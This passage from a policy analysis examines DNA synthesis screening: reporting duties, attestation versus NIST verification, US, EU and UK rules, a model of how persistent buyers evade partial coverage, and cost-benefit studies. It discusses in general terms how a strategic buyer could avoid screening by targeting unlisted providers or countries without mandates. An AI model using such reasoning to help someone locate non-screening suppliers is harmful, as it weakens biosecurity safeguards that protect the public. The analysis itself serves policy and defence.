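Providers have been reluctant to report customers since they began screening. The first industry consortium worked out a reporting procedure with the FBI in 2006, and Epstein and colleagues write that companies are still trying to balance reporting against customers' trust and the confidentiality of their research. The 2024 framework left reporting to the provider. Under NSTM-6, according to NTI, the Screener will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the provider will report any concern it can't resolve. A provider will therefore no longer be able to protect a good customer by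 withholding a flag from the authorities.

But many flagged orders are legitimate. If FBI agents receive every flag and have no biologists to sort them, a report of a dangerous order could sit unread among hundreds of reports of harmless ones. NIST is supposed to standardize the procedures and timelines, which should help, but NSTM-6 can't guarantee that the FBI will have the staff to review the reports.

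The EU proposal would give companies 24 hours to report a suspicious transaction, including an attempted one, to a national contact point linked to law enforcement and inspection authorities. In a country with no screening policy, a provider that wants to report a customer may not know whom to call. Reports may also not reach other countries. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can inhibit the sharing of information about suspicious customers, though this is often essential for detecting someone who tries several companies.

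Records allow an investigator to reconstruct a purchase later, and an auditor to see what a provider did with the orders its software flagged. The 2024 framework required providers to keep them for at least three years. NSTM-6 requires eight years, and the EU proposal sets three. An investigator who asked for records in the fifth year might find that a European provider had lawfully deleted them. Even complete records are of little use if the authority lacks the power to demand them or the staff to read them.

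### From attestation to verification

Under the 2024 framework, a buyer's main evidence that a provider screened was the provider's own statement. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long. The company states that it understands the purchasing requirement, "self-attests to complying" with the framework, and will update the statement if anything changes. Nothing in it suggests that the company screens badly, but a buyer can't learn from it which software the company uses, who reviews flagged orders, or whether anyone outside the company has tested the system.

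The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security set up a website listing companies that had attested, so that funded researchers could find them. This saved researchers time, but the list relied on the companies' own attestations.

The Biden administration's October 2023 order told NIST to develop specifications for screening and ways to assess whether providers met them, and told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had produced these materials when President Trump revoked the order almost 15 months later. NIST had consulted the industry, and EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) includes a draft NIST guide for providers. When the purchasing requirement took effect on April 26, 2025, there was no official method for checking compliance. Nine days later, Trump ordered that the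 framework be revised or replaced.

Attestation was meant to be only part of the system, but it became nearly all of it because the testing never happened. Attestation costs almost nothing, can start immediately, and gives an authority a specific public statement to hold a company to. California's new law depends on such statements. But the state's Attorney General will first have to find out that a statement is false, which even the company may not know if it screens badly in good faith.

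NSTM-6 requires tests instead of relying on providers' assurances. NIST must verify the Screeners and will red-team both Screeners and providers, with testers imitating a malicious customer to see what gets through. A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified Screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. This requirement applies only to new machines. In the report relayed by 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in laboratories, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to.

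Testing a provider properly takes many orders. If a provider wrongly fills one in ten of the orders it should stop, a single test order has only a 10 percent chance of exposing the failure. Ten test orders would expose it about 65 percent of the time, and an auditor would need 29 to reach 95 percent. Each order has to look like it comes from a real customer, so the testers need time and expertise as well as money for the DNA. The auditor would have to repeat this for every provider on the list, and again after major changes to the software.

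It is uncertain whether NIST has the money and time to do this. Its duties under NSTM-6 are subject to available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that the agency has a great deal to do in very little time. The policy allows 340 days for the whole phase-in, less time than NIST had under the Biden order. A provider can't qualify without a verified Screener, so a delay at NIST would leave funded laboratories with no approved company to buy from. The government would then probably postpone the requirement or approve tools after a superficial check. A superficial check would bring back something close to attestation, but with official approval.

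The health department, which will keep the public list of approved companies, has a similar problem. Mehta and Hopkins write that cuts to its workforce and budget have already stalled important biosecurity work. If the department is slow to remove a provider that fails a test, researchers will keep buying from that provider in good faith.

The sanctions, which include up to five years without federal funding, depend less on NIST's budget because they fall mainly on the buyer. The False Claims Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, so an employee who knows that a university made a false statement could start a case without waiting for an auditor.

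However, these penalties apply to laboratories that buy from the wrong company, not directly to listed companies that screen badly. A provider's main penalty is presumably losing its place on the list. That would be serious for a company that sells mostly to universities but trivial for one with few federally funded customers.

### One European text and 27 enforcers

The EU proposal puts the duty and the penalty on the seller. Companies, including online marketplaces, would have to verify each customer's identity and affiliation, assess their "legitimate need" for each transaction, and refuse suspicious ones. White & Case add that laboratories and universities would have similar duties, with limited exceptions for transfers within one organization. These duties would cover some of the informal sharing between scientists that a provider never sees.

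| | US framework, 2024 | NSTM-6 | Proposed EU Biotech Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that screening works | Provider's attestation | NIST tests of Screeners and providers | Audits by member states, according to risk |
| Reports | By the provider | By the Screener and the provider | Within 24 hours, to a national contact point |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years | 3 years |
| Main penalty falls on | The funded buyer | The funded buyer | The company that broke the rules |

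National authorities would carry out the audits and set fines of up to 5 percent of turnover for intentional or negligent violations. The proposal requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but leaves each government a lot of discretion. One government might hire molecular biologists and send test orders, while another might give the job to an existing, overworked inspectorate whose staff can check that a company has a screening policy but not whether the screening works.

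A large maximum fine does little to deter violations that are unlikely to be discovered. Suppose a provider faces a maximum fine of €5 million. If its national authority has a one in two chance of discovering a violation in a given year, the expected fine is at most €2.5 million a year. If the chance is one in 50, the expected fine is at most €100,000, which could easily be less than the company saves by not employing reviewers. Providers in two member states could face these different odds under the same regulation, and both could sell across the EU's single market.

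The EU would place a duty on every seller, but checks could be weak in some countries. The United States plans much more demanding tests, but only for companies that want federally funded customers. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would combine a broad duty with surprise tests, though Congress would still have to fund the staff to run them.

### A law without the protection

A country can therefore have a complete screening law and very little protection. Its providers may use outdated software, or approve flagged orders because nobody on staff can evaluate them, and the authorities may never find out. Its laws would look the same as those of a country where screening works. Mehta and Hopkins similarly write that without validated ways to measure whether screening tools work, mandates "risk becoming compliance exercises without substantive security value".

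One reply is that any screening system will fail some tests, and verification is valuable because it gets those failures fixed, as happened with AI-redesigned proteins. Researchers found a weakness, developers changed the software, and a second test measured the improvement and showed what weaknesses remained. After the test of 38 providers, however, the companies and the testers argued about what the result meant, and no US agency had a programme to retest the 36. A verified regime would make someone responsible for retesting, with the authority to remove a company that did not improve.

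This is a strong argument for verification, but it applies only where the tests take place and have consequences. It also doesn't justify waiting for a perfect testing system before requiring anyone to screen. A basic check will stop some careless or unsophisticated buyers and give regulators something to improve. But a government that passes a mandate and delays the testing should not assume it has the protection the statute describes.

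Public test results could direct a malicious buyer to the companies that failed. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose keeping enough uncertainty that such a buyer can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. Their proposal is in some tension with a public list of approved companies, although a company's absence from the list would not prove that it doesn't screen. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the list but keeping the details of failed tests confidential.

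The same authors set two targets for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The second target presumably covers only companies that screen. If so, the world could meet both targets while more than a quarter of companies didn't screen or failed the test.

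## How much protection partial coverage gives

A company that doesn't screen is a danger only if someone with a dangerous order reaches it. Some of these buyers would search for such a company, others might find one by chance, and some would give up after their first refusal. How much protection partial coverage gives therefore depends on what buyers know and on what happens to them after a provider turns them away.

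### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what everyone contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the level that the largest contributor provides, as when one laboratory develops a vaccine that the whole world can use. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level that the smallest contributor provides. The usual illustration is a low-lying island where each resident builds the dike on their own land, and the sea floods the whole island through the lowest stretch.

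Screening has elements of all three. The software is close to a best-shot good, because once someone releases a good free tool such as the Common Mechanism, any provider can run it. But whether an order gets checked depends on how buyers choose providers. If they choose at random, each company that starts screening makes a check more likely, so the contributions add up. If they know which companies don't screen, they can avoid the check as long as one such company exists, so the weakest-link rule applies.

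The rule also affects incentives. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. That makes sense on the island, where a resident who builds a low dike floods their own house. But the finding offers little reassurance about screening, because a provider that skips it saves money immediately and would suffer little more than anyone else from a resulting outbreak. The provider might not even be blamed, since without good records it is hard to trace misused DNA to the company that made it, as Sentinel Bio staff point out in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

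### A buyer who tries several providers

In a simple model, a share s of all providers screens orders, and each screening provider catches a bad order with probability d. A buyer who picks a provider at random is then refused with probability q = s × d. Each refusal ends the attempt for good with probability r, because the buyer gives up or the police step in. If it doesn't, the buyer picks again at random, up to k orders in total.

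The first order succeeds with probability 1 − q. The buyer places a second only if a provider refuses the first and the buyer carries on, which has probability q(1 − r), and the same factor applies again before each later order. Adding up the chances of success on each of the k orders gives:

P(success) = (1 − q) × (1 − (q(1 − r))^k) / (1 − q(1 − r))

When refusals have no consequence (r = 0), this reduces to 1 − q^k. The table shows the buyer's chance of success when d is 90 percent.

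| Share of providers that screen | One order | Up to five orders, no consequence | Up to five orders, half of refusals end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% | 71% |
| 60% | 46% | 95% | 63% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% | 43% |
| 95% | 15% | 54% | 25% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% | 18% |

If 80 percent of providers screen, a single order fails 72 percent of the time, but a buyer who can make five attempts without consequence succeeds about 81 percent of the time. If half of refusals stop the buyer from trying again, the chance of success falls to about 43 percent. It would be about the same, 41 percent, if every provider in the world screened but refused buyers faced no consequences.

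Consequences also remove most of the advantage of persistence. With r at one half, a buyer with unlimited attempts would succeed 44 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a buyer with ten attempts and no consequences.

Extra coverage protects more when coverage is already high. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent of providers barely changes a persistent buyer's chance of success. Raising it from 80 to 95 percent cuts that chance from 81 to 54 percent, or from 43 to 25 percent if half of refusals end the attempt.

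These figures assume that every provider is equally likely to get the order, whatever its size, and that fear of getting caught deters nobody from placing a first order. The second assumption may make screening look weaker than it is. The figures also assume that providers' mistakes are independent of each other. If every screening provider instead missed the same one in ten orders, perhaps because they all used the same software, the 81 percent would fall to about 71. But the assumed 90 percent detection rate may be too high. With the 68 percent from the earlier example of imperfect software and reviewers, the 43 percent would rise to about 63. "Success" means only that a provider ships the order, and the buyer would still need the skill to use it.

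The most important assumption is that the buyer picks a provider at random. In the weakest-link case, a buyer who knows which providers don't screen will order from one of them and succeed the first time, whether those providers make up half the industry or 5 percent of it. If a quarter of buyers knew which providers don't screen and the rest chose at random, the overall chance of success at 80 percent coverage would be about 58 percent instead of 43 percent.

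### Counting providers and counting orders

Nobody knows the real value of s. The best public source is the Global DNA Synthesis Map from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the Swiss foundation that maintains the Common Mechanism. Zakaria and colleagues report from the map that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, about 10 percent, have publicly identifiable screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) gives a larger total from the same map, about 1,000 companies in 81 countries. Of these, 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to, while the practices of the rest are largely unknown.

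The 69 is a minimum, because a company can screen without advertising it. The total of 700 also includes resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, according to IBBIS's own description, copied on Longterm Wiki. According to IFP, only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and up to five times as many make short pieces. If all 69 made gene-length DNA, they would be about a third of the companies that do.

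According to the same IBBIS description, more than 500 of the companies would need to screen their orders to be sure of complying with local policy. IBBIS counts export controls and pathogen licences among those policies, so a company can break the law by shipping an unscreened order even where no law requires screening.

Coverage is much higher when measured by volume of orders. AEI cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Jaime Yassif of NTI also infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened, because members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) have an estimated 80 percent of the market. That inference assumes that members screen every order, that nobody else screens, and that a company's share of the market equals its share of orders.

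The 80 percent figure is uncertain. It goes back to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's (IGSC) own 2009 estimate, which RAND notes is still unverified. In 2022 EBRC wrote that the percentages of screened and unscreened DNA were unknown. RAND also cites a market analysis in which five large companies, all IGSC members, have 45 to 50 percent of global gene synthesis revenue. Most orders probably go through some screening, but nobody has measured how many.

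The right number to use depends on how a malicious buyer shops. Someone who behaves like an ordinary customer will probably go to a large, familiar company, so the share of orders covered is the better guide to their chance of being screened. For someone who works through a directory, the better guide is the share of providers that screen. If only the 69 known companies screened, that buyer would succeed about 95 percent of the time even if half of refusals ended the attempt (top row of the table). A law that brings in one large provider can therefore greatly increase the share of orders covered but do very little to stop a buyer who is willing to use a small company.

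### Whom partial coverage stops

Zakaria and colleagues take the weakest-link view of deliberate misuse, in which the least strict provider limits the value of everyone else's checks. Malicious actors don't have to defeat those checks, they write, because "they need only bypass them geographically". IFP rejects this reasoning in its strategy, arguing that it counts only denial (blocking orders at the point of sale) and leaves out deterrence and monitoring. A buyer who can't tell which companies screen has to risk an investigation or not order at all.

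They compare screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars so that police could track them after a theft. They report that car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack in the 1980s and 1990s, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had the transmitter.

The comparison with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars, makes low coverage look more effective than it would be for DNA screening. If 2 percent of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one that does. Someone who wants DNA for a single attack might place only a few orders, so 2 percent coverage would hardly deter them. The paper's own modelling also shows that patchy screening achieves almost nothing. Uncertainty can still deter attackers, as it does car thieves, if the chance of detection over a handful of orders is high enough to matter.

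RAND's EU analysis, which Sentinel Bio helped to fund, addresses the disagreement by dividing attackers into two groups. Naive attackers don't know about screening and order from any company. Strategic attackers look first for an EU company that doesn't screen, then for one abroad. If they find neither, they try other workarounds, and they give up if those fail too. Each workaround has a small chance of ruining the plan through extra cost or poor material.

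RAND estimates average net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a condition on EU research funding and €4.6 billion from a mandate. The benefits rise faster than coverage, partly because strategic attackers have fewer companies to turn to. These estimates depend on some very uncertain inputs, including a 1 percent chance in 2027 of a human-caused outbreak on the scale of COVID-19. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7 percent of the simulations.

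The sensitivity tests are more informative than the totals. Under voluntary guidance, the estimated benefits depended most on the share of attackers who look for a non-screening company inside the EU. Under a mandate, that assumption was no longer among the ten most important, but the share of attackers able to import DNA from outside the EU still was. This fits the weakest-link view, which predicts that once a mandate closes the gaps inside the EU, the remaining weakness is outside it.

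However, RAND attributes roughly half of the risk to accidents rather than deliberate attacks. About half of those accidents would happen in laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, and screening would not prevent them because the laboratories could still buy what they needed. But it would stop almost all accidents in other laboratories if their orders were screened. An amateur with a badly planned experiment, or a scientist who orders the wrong sequence by mistake, has no reason to look for a company that doesn't screen, so each additional provider that screens adds protection against these accidents, even when coverage is low.

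Zakaria and colleagues also accept that imperfect measures can be useful together. They describe screening as one layer in a "Swiss cheese" model of defence, in which every layer has holes but a threat gets through only where the holes line up. Other layers include customer checks, export licensing, biosafety rules at research institutions and disease surveillance.

If three layers each stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight would get through, provided the layers failed independently. They may not. Zakaria and colleagues report from IBBIS's mapping of more than 60 countries that places with no explicit policy on DNA synthesis also tend to have providers with no screening infrastructure. A buyer who orders from such a country might avoid several layers at once, in which case far more than one attempt in eight would get through. The buyer would still face the layers they can't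 choose, such as disease surveillance or the biosafety rules where they work.

The two positions are therefore mostly about different people. Partial coverage protects well against accidents, careless customers and attackers who know little about the industry. It protects much less against a patient attacker who researches providers first, and who is also more likely to have the skill to use the DNA. So stopping 80 percent of bad orders could prevent much less than 80 percent of the expected harm.

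AI may also move people from one group to the other. Finding out which companies check their orders takes research, which AI agents have become good at. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with this search would also protect DNA screening, at least against people who couldn't do the search themselves.

### The 80 percent goal

Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030, with buyers still unsure which ones don't. This goal comes partly from a model that its staff built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. According to IFP, the model resembles the calculation above, but it also includes the chance that deterrence or the police stop the buyer before the first order and the chance that the buyer identifies a company that doesn't screen.

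In Sentinel Bio's model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of providers barely changed the risk, but the risk fell quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60 percent. The simpler calculation has no such turning point. At 60 percent coverage, a buyer who can try five times without penalty still succeeds 95 percent of the time. Sentinel Bio's model varied deterrence and the chance of arrest as well as coverage, which may explain the difference. If so, the steep improvement depends on police and reporting systems that mostly don't exist yet. Sentinel Bio describes 80 percent as a target rather than a threshold, and says 75 percent would already be far better than 30.

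Reaching 80 percent coverage would take more than Western legislation. According to IFP, 33 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, 25 percent are in the United States and 11 percent are in the EU. If all three had mandates and every company obeyed, coverage would be about 70 percent, and about a third of providers elsewhere would still have to screen to reach the goal. If China had no mandate, more than two thirds of all providers outside the United States and the EU would have to screen voluntarily. In its Manifund funding proposal, *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, IBBIS also considers China and India necessary for reaching 80 percent. It says that fewer than ten people worldwide work full-time on directly persuading companies to adopt screening tools.

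The location of the remaining 20 percent also matters. Suppose that every provider in China, the United States and the EU screens, a third of providers elsewhere do, and half of refusals end a buyer's attempt. Total coverage is about 80 percent, and a buyer who picks providers at random succeeds about 43 percent of the time. A buyer who avoids the countries with mandates succeeds about 82 percent of the time, because only a third of the other providers screen. That buyer doesn't need inside knowledge of any company, because the laws are public.

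IFP responds that some providers screen even where no law requires it, so a buyer can't safely assume that any given company won't. This is a good reason to care about voluntary screening in those countries, since each additional company that screens adds to buyers' uncertainty out of proportion to its sales. But one third is not much uncertainty, and it would hardly deter a buyer who expects no consequences from a refusal.

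Public lists of approved companies also reduce buyers' uncertainty about which companies screen, and more so as the lists become more complete. If 80 percent of companies screen but the lists name only 10 percent of all companies, an unlisted company still has a 78 percent chance of screening. If the lists name 75 percent, that chance drops to 20 percent. A list therefore does little harm while it is short. As it grows, companies that don't screen become easier to find, though that is also when legitimate customers and regulators need the list most.

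Sentinel Bio is not fully confident in screening. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues wrote that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, and that screening as a whole could become less robust than they had hoped. They now see relaying warning signs to law enforcement as an increasingly crucial addition to refusing orders.

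### Passing on a refusal

In the calculation, r depends largely on whether anyone hears about a refusal, and at present often nobody does. Providers told RAND that they had no established way to report concerning orders to authorities outside the IGSC. They had contacts in the United Kingdom and the United States but knew of none for the EU, and they didn't know what happened after a report. This evidence is weak because RAND interviewed only three European providers. But if they are typical, Europe is closer to the column in which refusals have no consequence.

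Reporting a refused order to one's own government is not enough. Suppose a provider in one country refuses an order from a buyer in another, who then sends it to a provider in a third. Police in the first country may have no authority over the buyer, and the second provider doesn't know about the refusal. The warning has to reach the authorities where the buyer lives, who can investigate, and other providers, who can look more closely at the next order. American and European rules direct companies to report to their own authorities, so the rules would affect this buyer only if those authorities passed the information on.

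Providers are reluctant to report customers partly because of their contracts. According to Wheeler and colleagues, they generally promise not to share a customer's identity or sequences with third parties, and some consider these promises critical to their business. Rose and colleagues recommend secure infrastructure for sharing flags between providers and a designated body to receive reports, but they expect companies to want to disclose only selected details. They would consider it suspicious enough to report if a customer repeatedly tried to buy sequences of concern with slight changes and no scientific justification. If the customer split those attempts among several companies, the companies might not notice the repetition.

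Zakaria and colleagues propose legally protected channels for sharing anonymised data on rejected sequences and attempts to get around the checks. This would ease the privacy problem and could reveal patterns across the industry. It wouldn't help a provider recognise the same person coming back, since that requires a name or another stable identifier. IFP suggests a shared credential that researchers would get by proving their legitimacy once and could then use at every provider. The system could also detect suspicious activity spread over several companies, but a buyer could avoid it by going to a provider that didn't ask for the credential.

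Sharing the names of refused customers would affect innocent people. RAND consulted compliance staff at screening companies and predicted that, under new rules, providers would wrongly refuse 100 to 1,100 of every million orders they screened (0.01 to 0.11 percent). That is almost certainly many more than the number of malicious orders. If every refusal went into a shared blacklist, a scientist at a little-known institution could be unable to order DNA from any provider because one reviewer couldn't verify an address. Any report of a refusal would need to include the reason, and the customer would need a way to challenge it.

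The design also affects the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio wants to preserve. If a shared record named the company behind each refusal, a leak would reveal companies that screen. An intermediary could avoid this by telling a provider only that a customer needs a closer look, without naming the company that refused the earlier order.

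## Why countries differ in cost, capacity and political will

Increasing coverage means reaching companies that don't screen and governments that don't require them to. Some companies avoid screening because they would lose business. Some governments have nobody who could write or enforce a rule, while others have the people but have prioritized other work. These obstacles often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a free screening tool helps a company that can't afford to build one, but it doesn't help pass a bill that has stalled in parliament.

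### The price of screening when competitors don't

A provider pays the whole cost of its screening, but the screening protects everyone, including competitors that don't screen. The 2009 dispute that *Nature* called a "standards war" was partly about this free-rider problem, which persists. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that a company that screens may also lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. The World Economic Forum's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* warned that screening was becoming more expensive relative to providers' other costs, which made it more tempting to cut.

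Checking that customers are legitimate is cheap for most orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order. RAND assumes that clearing a flagged order costs €100, though some companies report customer checks for as little as $20. RAND expects providers to flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders under new rules, so at €100 per flagged order, the cost would average €0.50 to €4 across all orders.

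A legal duty brings other costs, such as lawyers, management time and paperwork. RAND assumes these would be one to three times the direct cost, based on a Canadian estimate of how regulation in general affects productivity. It expects a mandate to raise the total cost of ordering by about 20 percent, including buyers' own compliance work.

The cost of screening matters a lot to a company that competes on price, but not to most of its customers. Synthetic DNA and RNA usually make up less than 1 percent of a research budget, so screening would add at most 0.2 percent to the cost of research. The main difficulty is therefore that a company can lose sales by screening when its competitors don't. If they all had to screen, they could all pass the cost on, and few customers would have reason to complain.

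A clear standard might also make screening cheaper. AEI interviewed providers and scientists who buy synthetic DNA, and nearly all of them said the biggest cost was uncertainty about what counts as "good enough" screening. Providers don't know whether they are spending more than they need to, and scientists don't know which orders a company will flag or what documents it will then want. AEI was arguing for a mandate, and interviews can't measure the size of this cost, but free software would not remove it.

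### What the cost-benefit studies assume

In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of mandatory screening in the United Kingdom. According to AEI, the analysis found that every £1 spent on screening orders of more than 50 letters yields about £3.50 in security benefits, measured as lower expected harm from pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. AEI expects a broadly similar result for the United States, where larger companies can spread their fixed costs over more orders.

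RAND adapted the British model for its EU study, so the two favourable results are not independent. RAND discloses that Sentinel Bio commissioned the EU study. The table shows RAND's central estimates for three policies, each compared with current practice.

| EU policy | Net benefit in 2036 | Average yearly net benefit over ten years | Benefit per €1 spent, 2036 | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
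| Voluntary guidance | €193 million | €140 million | About €5 | 1% |
| Condition on research funding | €1.1 billion | €780 million | About €7 | 6% |
| Mandate | €4.6 billion | €3.5 billion | About €6 | 35% |

RAND's summary presents the larger figures as yearly averages, but its detailed results show they are for 2036, when the market would be bigger. The funding condition gives the best return per euro because it costs little. The mandate does far more good in total, since it stops almost six times as many attacks.

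Nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing very rare, very large disasters. RAND assumes a 1 percent chance of an outbreak on the scale of COVID-19 in 2027, rising as the synthesis market grows. Experts in a forecasting exercise gave a somewhat higher figure of 1.5 percent a year. RAND puts the harm to the EU from such an outbreak at between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. It then estimates how likely the outbreak is to start with an EU order, and how likely screening is to stop it.

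According to RAND, the mandate's costs would exceed its benefits only if the yearly chance of such an outbreak were below 0.06 percent, or about once in 1,700 years. That threshold looks too low. In RAND's model, the benefits are about six times the costs and change almost in proportion to this probability, so the break-even point should be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The mandate would still pay for itself if the experts had overestimated the risk fivefold, but probably not if they had overestimated it tenfold.

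RAND also tested its assumptions one at a time. The mandate's benefits would not cover its costs if the harm it prevented were below €1 trillion per outbreak, if fewer than 20 percent complied, or if more than 11 percent of EU research stopped or moved abroad, compared with the 0.6 percent RAND expects. Smaller errors could have the same effect in combination. For example, the benefits would fall short if both the probability and the harm were a third of what RAND assumes, although neither change would be enough alone.

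A government that accepts the experts' forecast therefore has a strong economic case for a mandate. But people who think hardly anyone could turn ordered DNA into a pandemic virus will reject the forecast and most of the estimated benefit that depends on it. The studies are useful to both sides because they show how low the risk would have to be for screening not to be worth its cost.

### Why a country might wait for others

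Governments, like companies, can free-ride on others' screening. Because outbreaks cross borders, a country that requires its providers to screen pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit.

Based on RAND's averages, an EU mandate would cost €660 million a year and prevent €4.1 billion in expected harm to the EU. As a rough illustration, suppose that a country with 1 percent of the EU's economy acted alone, and that costs, risks and harm were all proportional to size. It would pay €6.6 million and prevent €41 million in harm across the EU, but only about €410,000 of that would be harm to itself. Even if its own benefit were ten times larger, it would still be less than the cost.

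The British result suggests that a larger economy can benefit overall from acting alone. A small economy has much more reason to join a common rule than to act first, which supports legislating at EU level. Even the EU would depend on other countries, since most of the attacks that get past an EU mandate in RAND's model use DNA from foreign companies.

### Countries with nobody to do the work

IBBIS conducted interviews in 15 African countries, where researchers reported little or no screening by the providers they used. IBBIS attributed this largely to the lack of clear DNA synthesis regulations in most African countries. Zakaria and colleagues, two of whom work for IBBIS and the screening organization SecureDNA, cite the interviews as evidence that many countries have never considered a screening policy and are not opposed to one.

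The interviews are better evidence that screening rules are missing than that providers fail to screen, because a researcher who orders only harmless sequences may never notice the screening. Zakaria and colleagues point out that the lack of rules affects even providers that want to screen, since they get no official recognition for it and have no clear way to report a suspicious order.

A small regulator would need legal power to inspect and penalize providers, a contact point with a link to the police, and a few people who can judge whether an order makes scientific sense. It could copy another country's list of sequences of concern. RAND estimates that EU governments would together spend about €17 million a year enforcing a mandate, an average of roughly €630,000 per country, which might pay for a handful of specialists.

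Many governments could raise that money but might not find the specialists. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, too few for one in each country. Shared regional bodies would use this expertise better than dozens of separate national offices.

Some countries could start with much less. IBBIS's map shows providers in 81 countries, so more than half of the world's states have no known provider to inspect, and their laboratories buy from abroad. These states could tell their universities to use providers that screen, and name an office to confirm to foreign providers that a laboratory exists and is approved for its work. Scientists would benefit too, because a provider that can't verify an unfamiliar institution may refuse its order.

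Africa already has a shared starting point for wider biosecurity laws. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, has a regional legal framework that countries can adapt to their own systems. The first four to do so were Zambia, Botswana, Lesotho and Sierra Leone, which Mutesi, Maruta and colleagues examine in *Domestication of the African regional biosafety and biosecurity legislative framework*. Africa CDC's evaluation of its 2021–2025 programme, *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*, recommends speeding up legal adoption and continuing to support people after their training. It also recommends more work on new technologies and with private companies, and DNA screening would fit naturally into that work.

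### Capable countries that delayed

New Zealand has a functioning regulatory system, but its screening requirement is held up in a much larger reform of gene technology law. By March 2026, the coalition parties had failed in talks to resolve their differences over the bill. Attaching a small technical measure to a bigger bill is understandable, since it may have little chance of getting legislative time on its own, but disputes over the bigger bill can then delay it. The EU has taken the same risk by putting screening into its Biotech Act.

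In the United States, screening had support from both parties and much of the industry, but 18 months passed between President Trump's order of May 2025 and the policy that carried it out. Mehta and Hopkins blame slow progress on biosecurity on cuts at the health department, a Congress that passes very few bills, and disputes over which committee or agency is in charge, though they do not show how much each contributed to this delay. A wealthy state can evidently create its own capacity problem, and another statement of support will not help much to solve it.

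The delay also affected companies that make screening tools. Several researchers who wanted to sell new tools told AEI that they had trouble attracting investors and business partners while future requirements were unclear. Delaying a rule can therefore slow the development of tools that would lower the cost of complying with it.

Britain kept its guidance voluntary despite a favourable cost-benefit study. In *Genetics*, a written parliamentary answer dated February 11, a minister confirmed that the science department invited the think tank to present its findings in January (Vallance, 2026). The minister promised only that the department would keep monitoring how many organizations follow the guidance. Two months is a short time for a government to change its policy, but the study plainly was not enough to persuade it to make the guidance mandatory in that time.

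*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards* plausibly attributes this kind of caution to the lack of an agreed standard. Without one, officials fear that a mandate would stifle innovation, let big companies shape the rules, or conflict with rules elsewhere. A tested standard that several countries accept might address those concerns, but more evidence of the danger from pathogens would not.

### Distrust between the United States and China

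Mehta and Hopkins explain the spread of screening policies by market size and informal contacts among officials. In their view, New Zealand acted despite its small market because its officials have these contacts, while China and India have large markets but weaker diplomatic engagement with the United States. So few governments have acted that this is weak evidence for a general theory. Contact alone has not been enough. Wheeler and colleagues mention meetings on screening in Germany and China in 2012 and 2013, and a briefing on the Common Mechanism in New Delhi in 2022, yet neither China nor India has a known national screening policy.

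Distrust is another obstacle. After federal agents discovered an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals according to Mehta and Hopkins, there were calls for tighter biosecurity rules, especially for Chinese providers. AEI wrote in January 2026 that the US government knew little about China's synthesis industry and only one Chinese company had attested to following the American framework.

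American supporters of screening sometimes add to Chinese distrust. The American Enterprise Institute argues that a mandate would strengthen American companies against cheaper and less secure foreign competitors. That argument may win votes in Congress, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the rule is partly about trade. Companies have cooperated more easily. Some of China's largest providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, although American companies lead it.

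### Tools and standards that countries can share

The distrust extends to screening software. Wheeler and colleagues write that US defence and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early work on screening databases and tools. The developers worked out of public view, and export controls limited what they could share. Foreign companies had good reason to hesitate before running their customers' secret designs through these tools.

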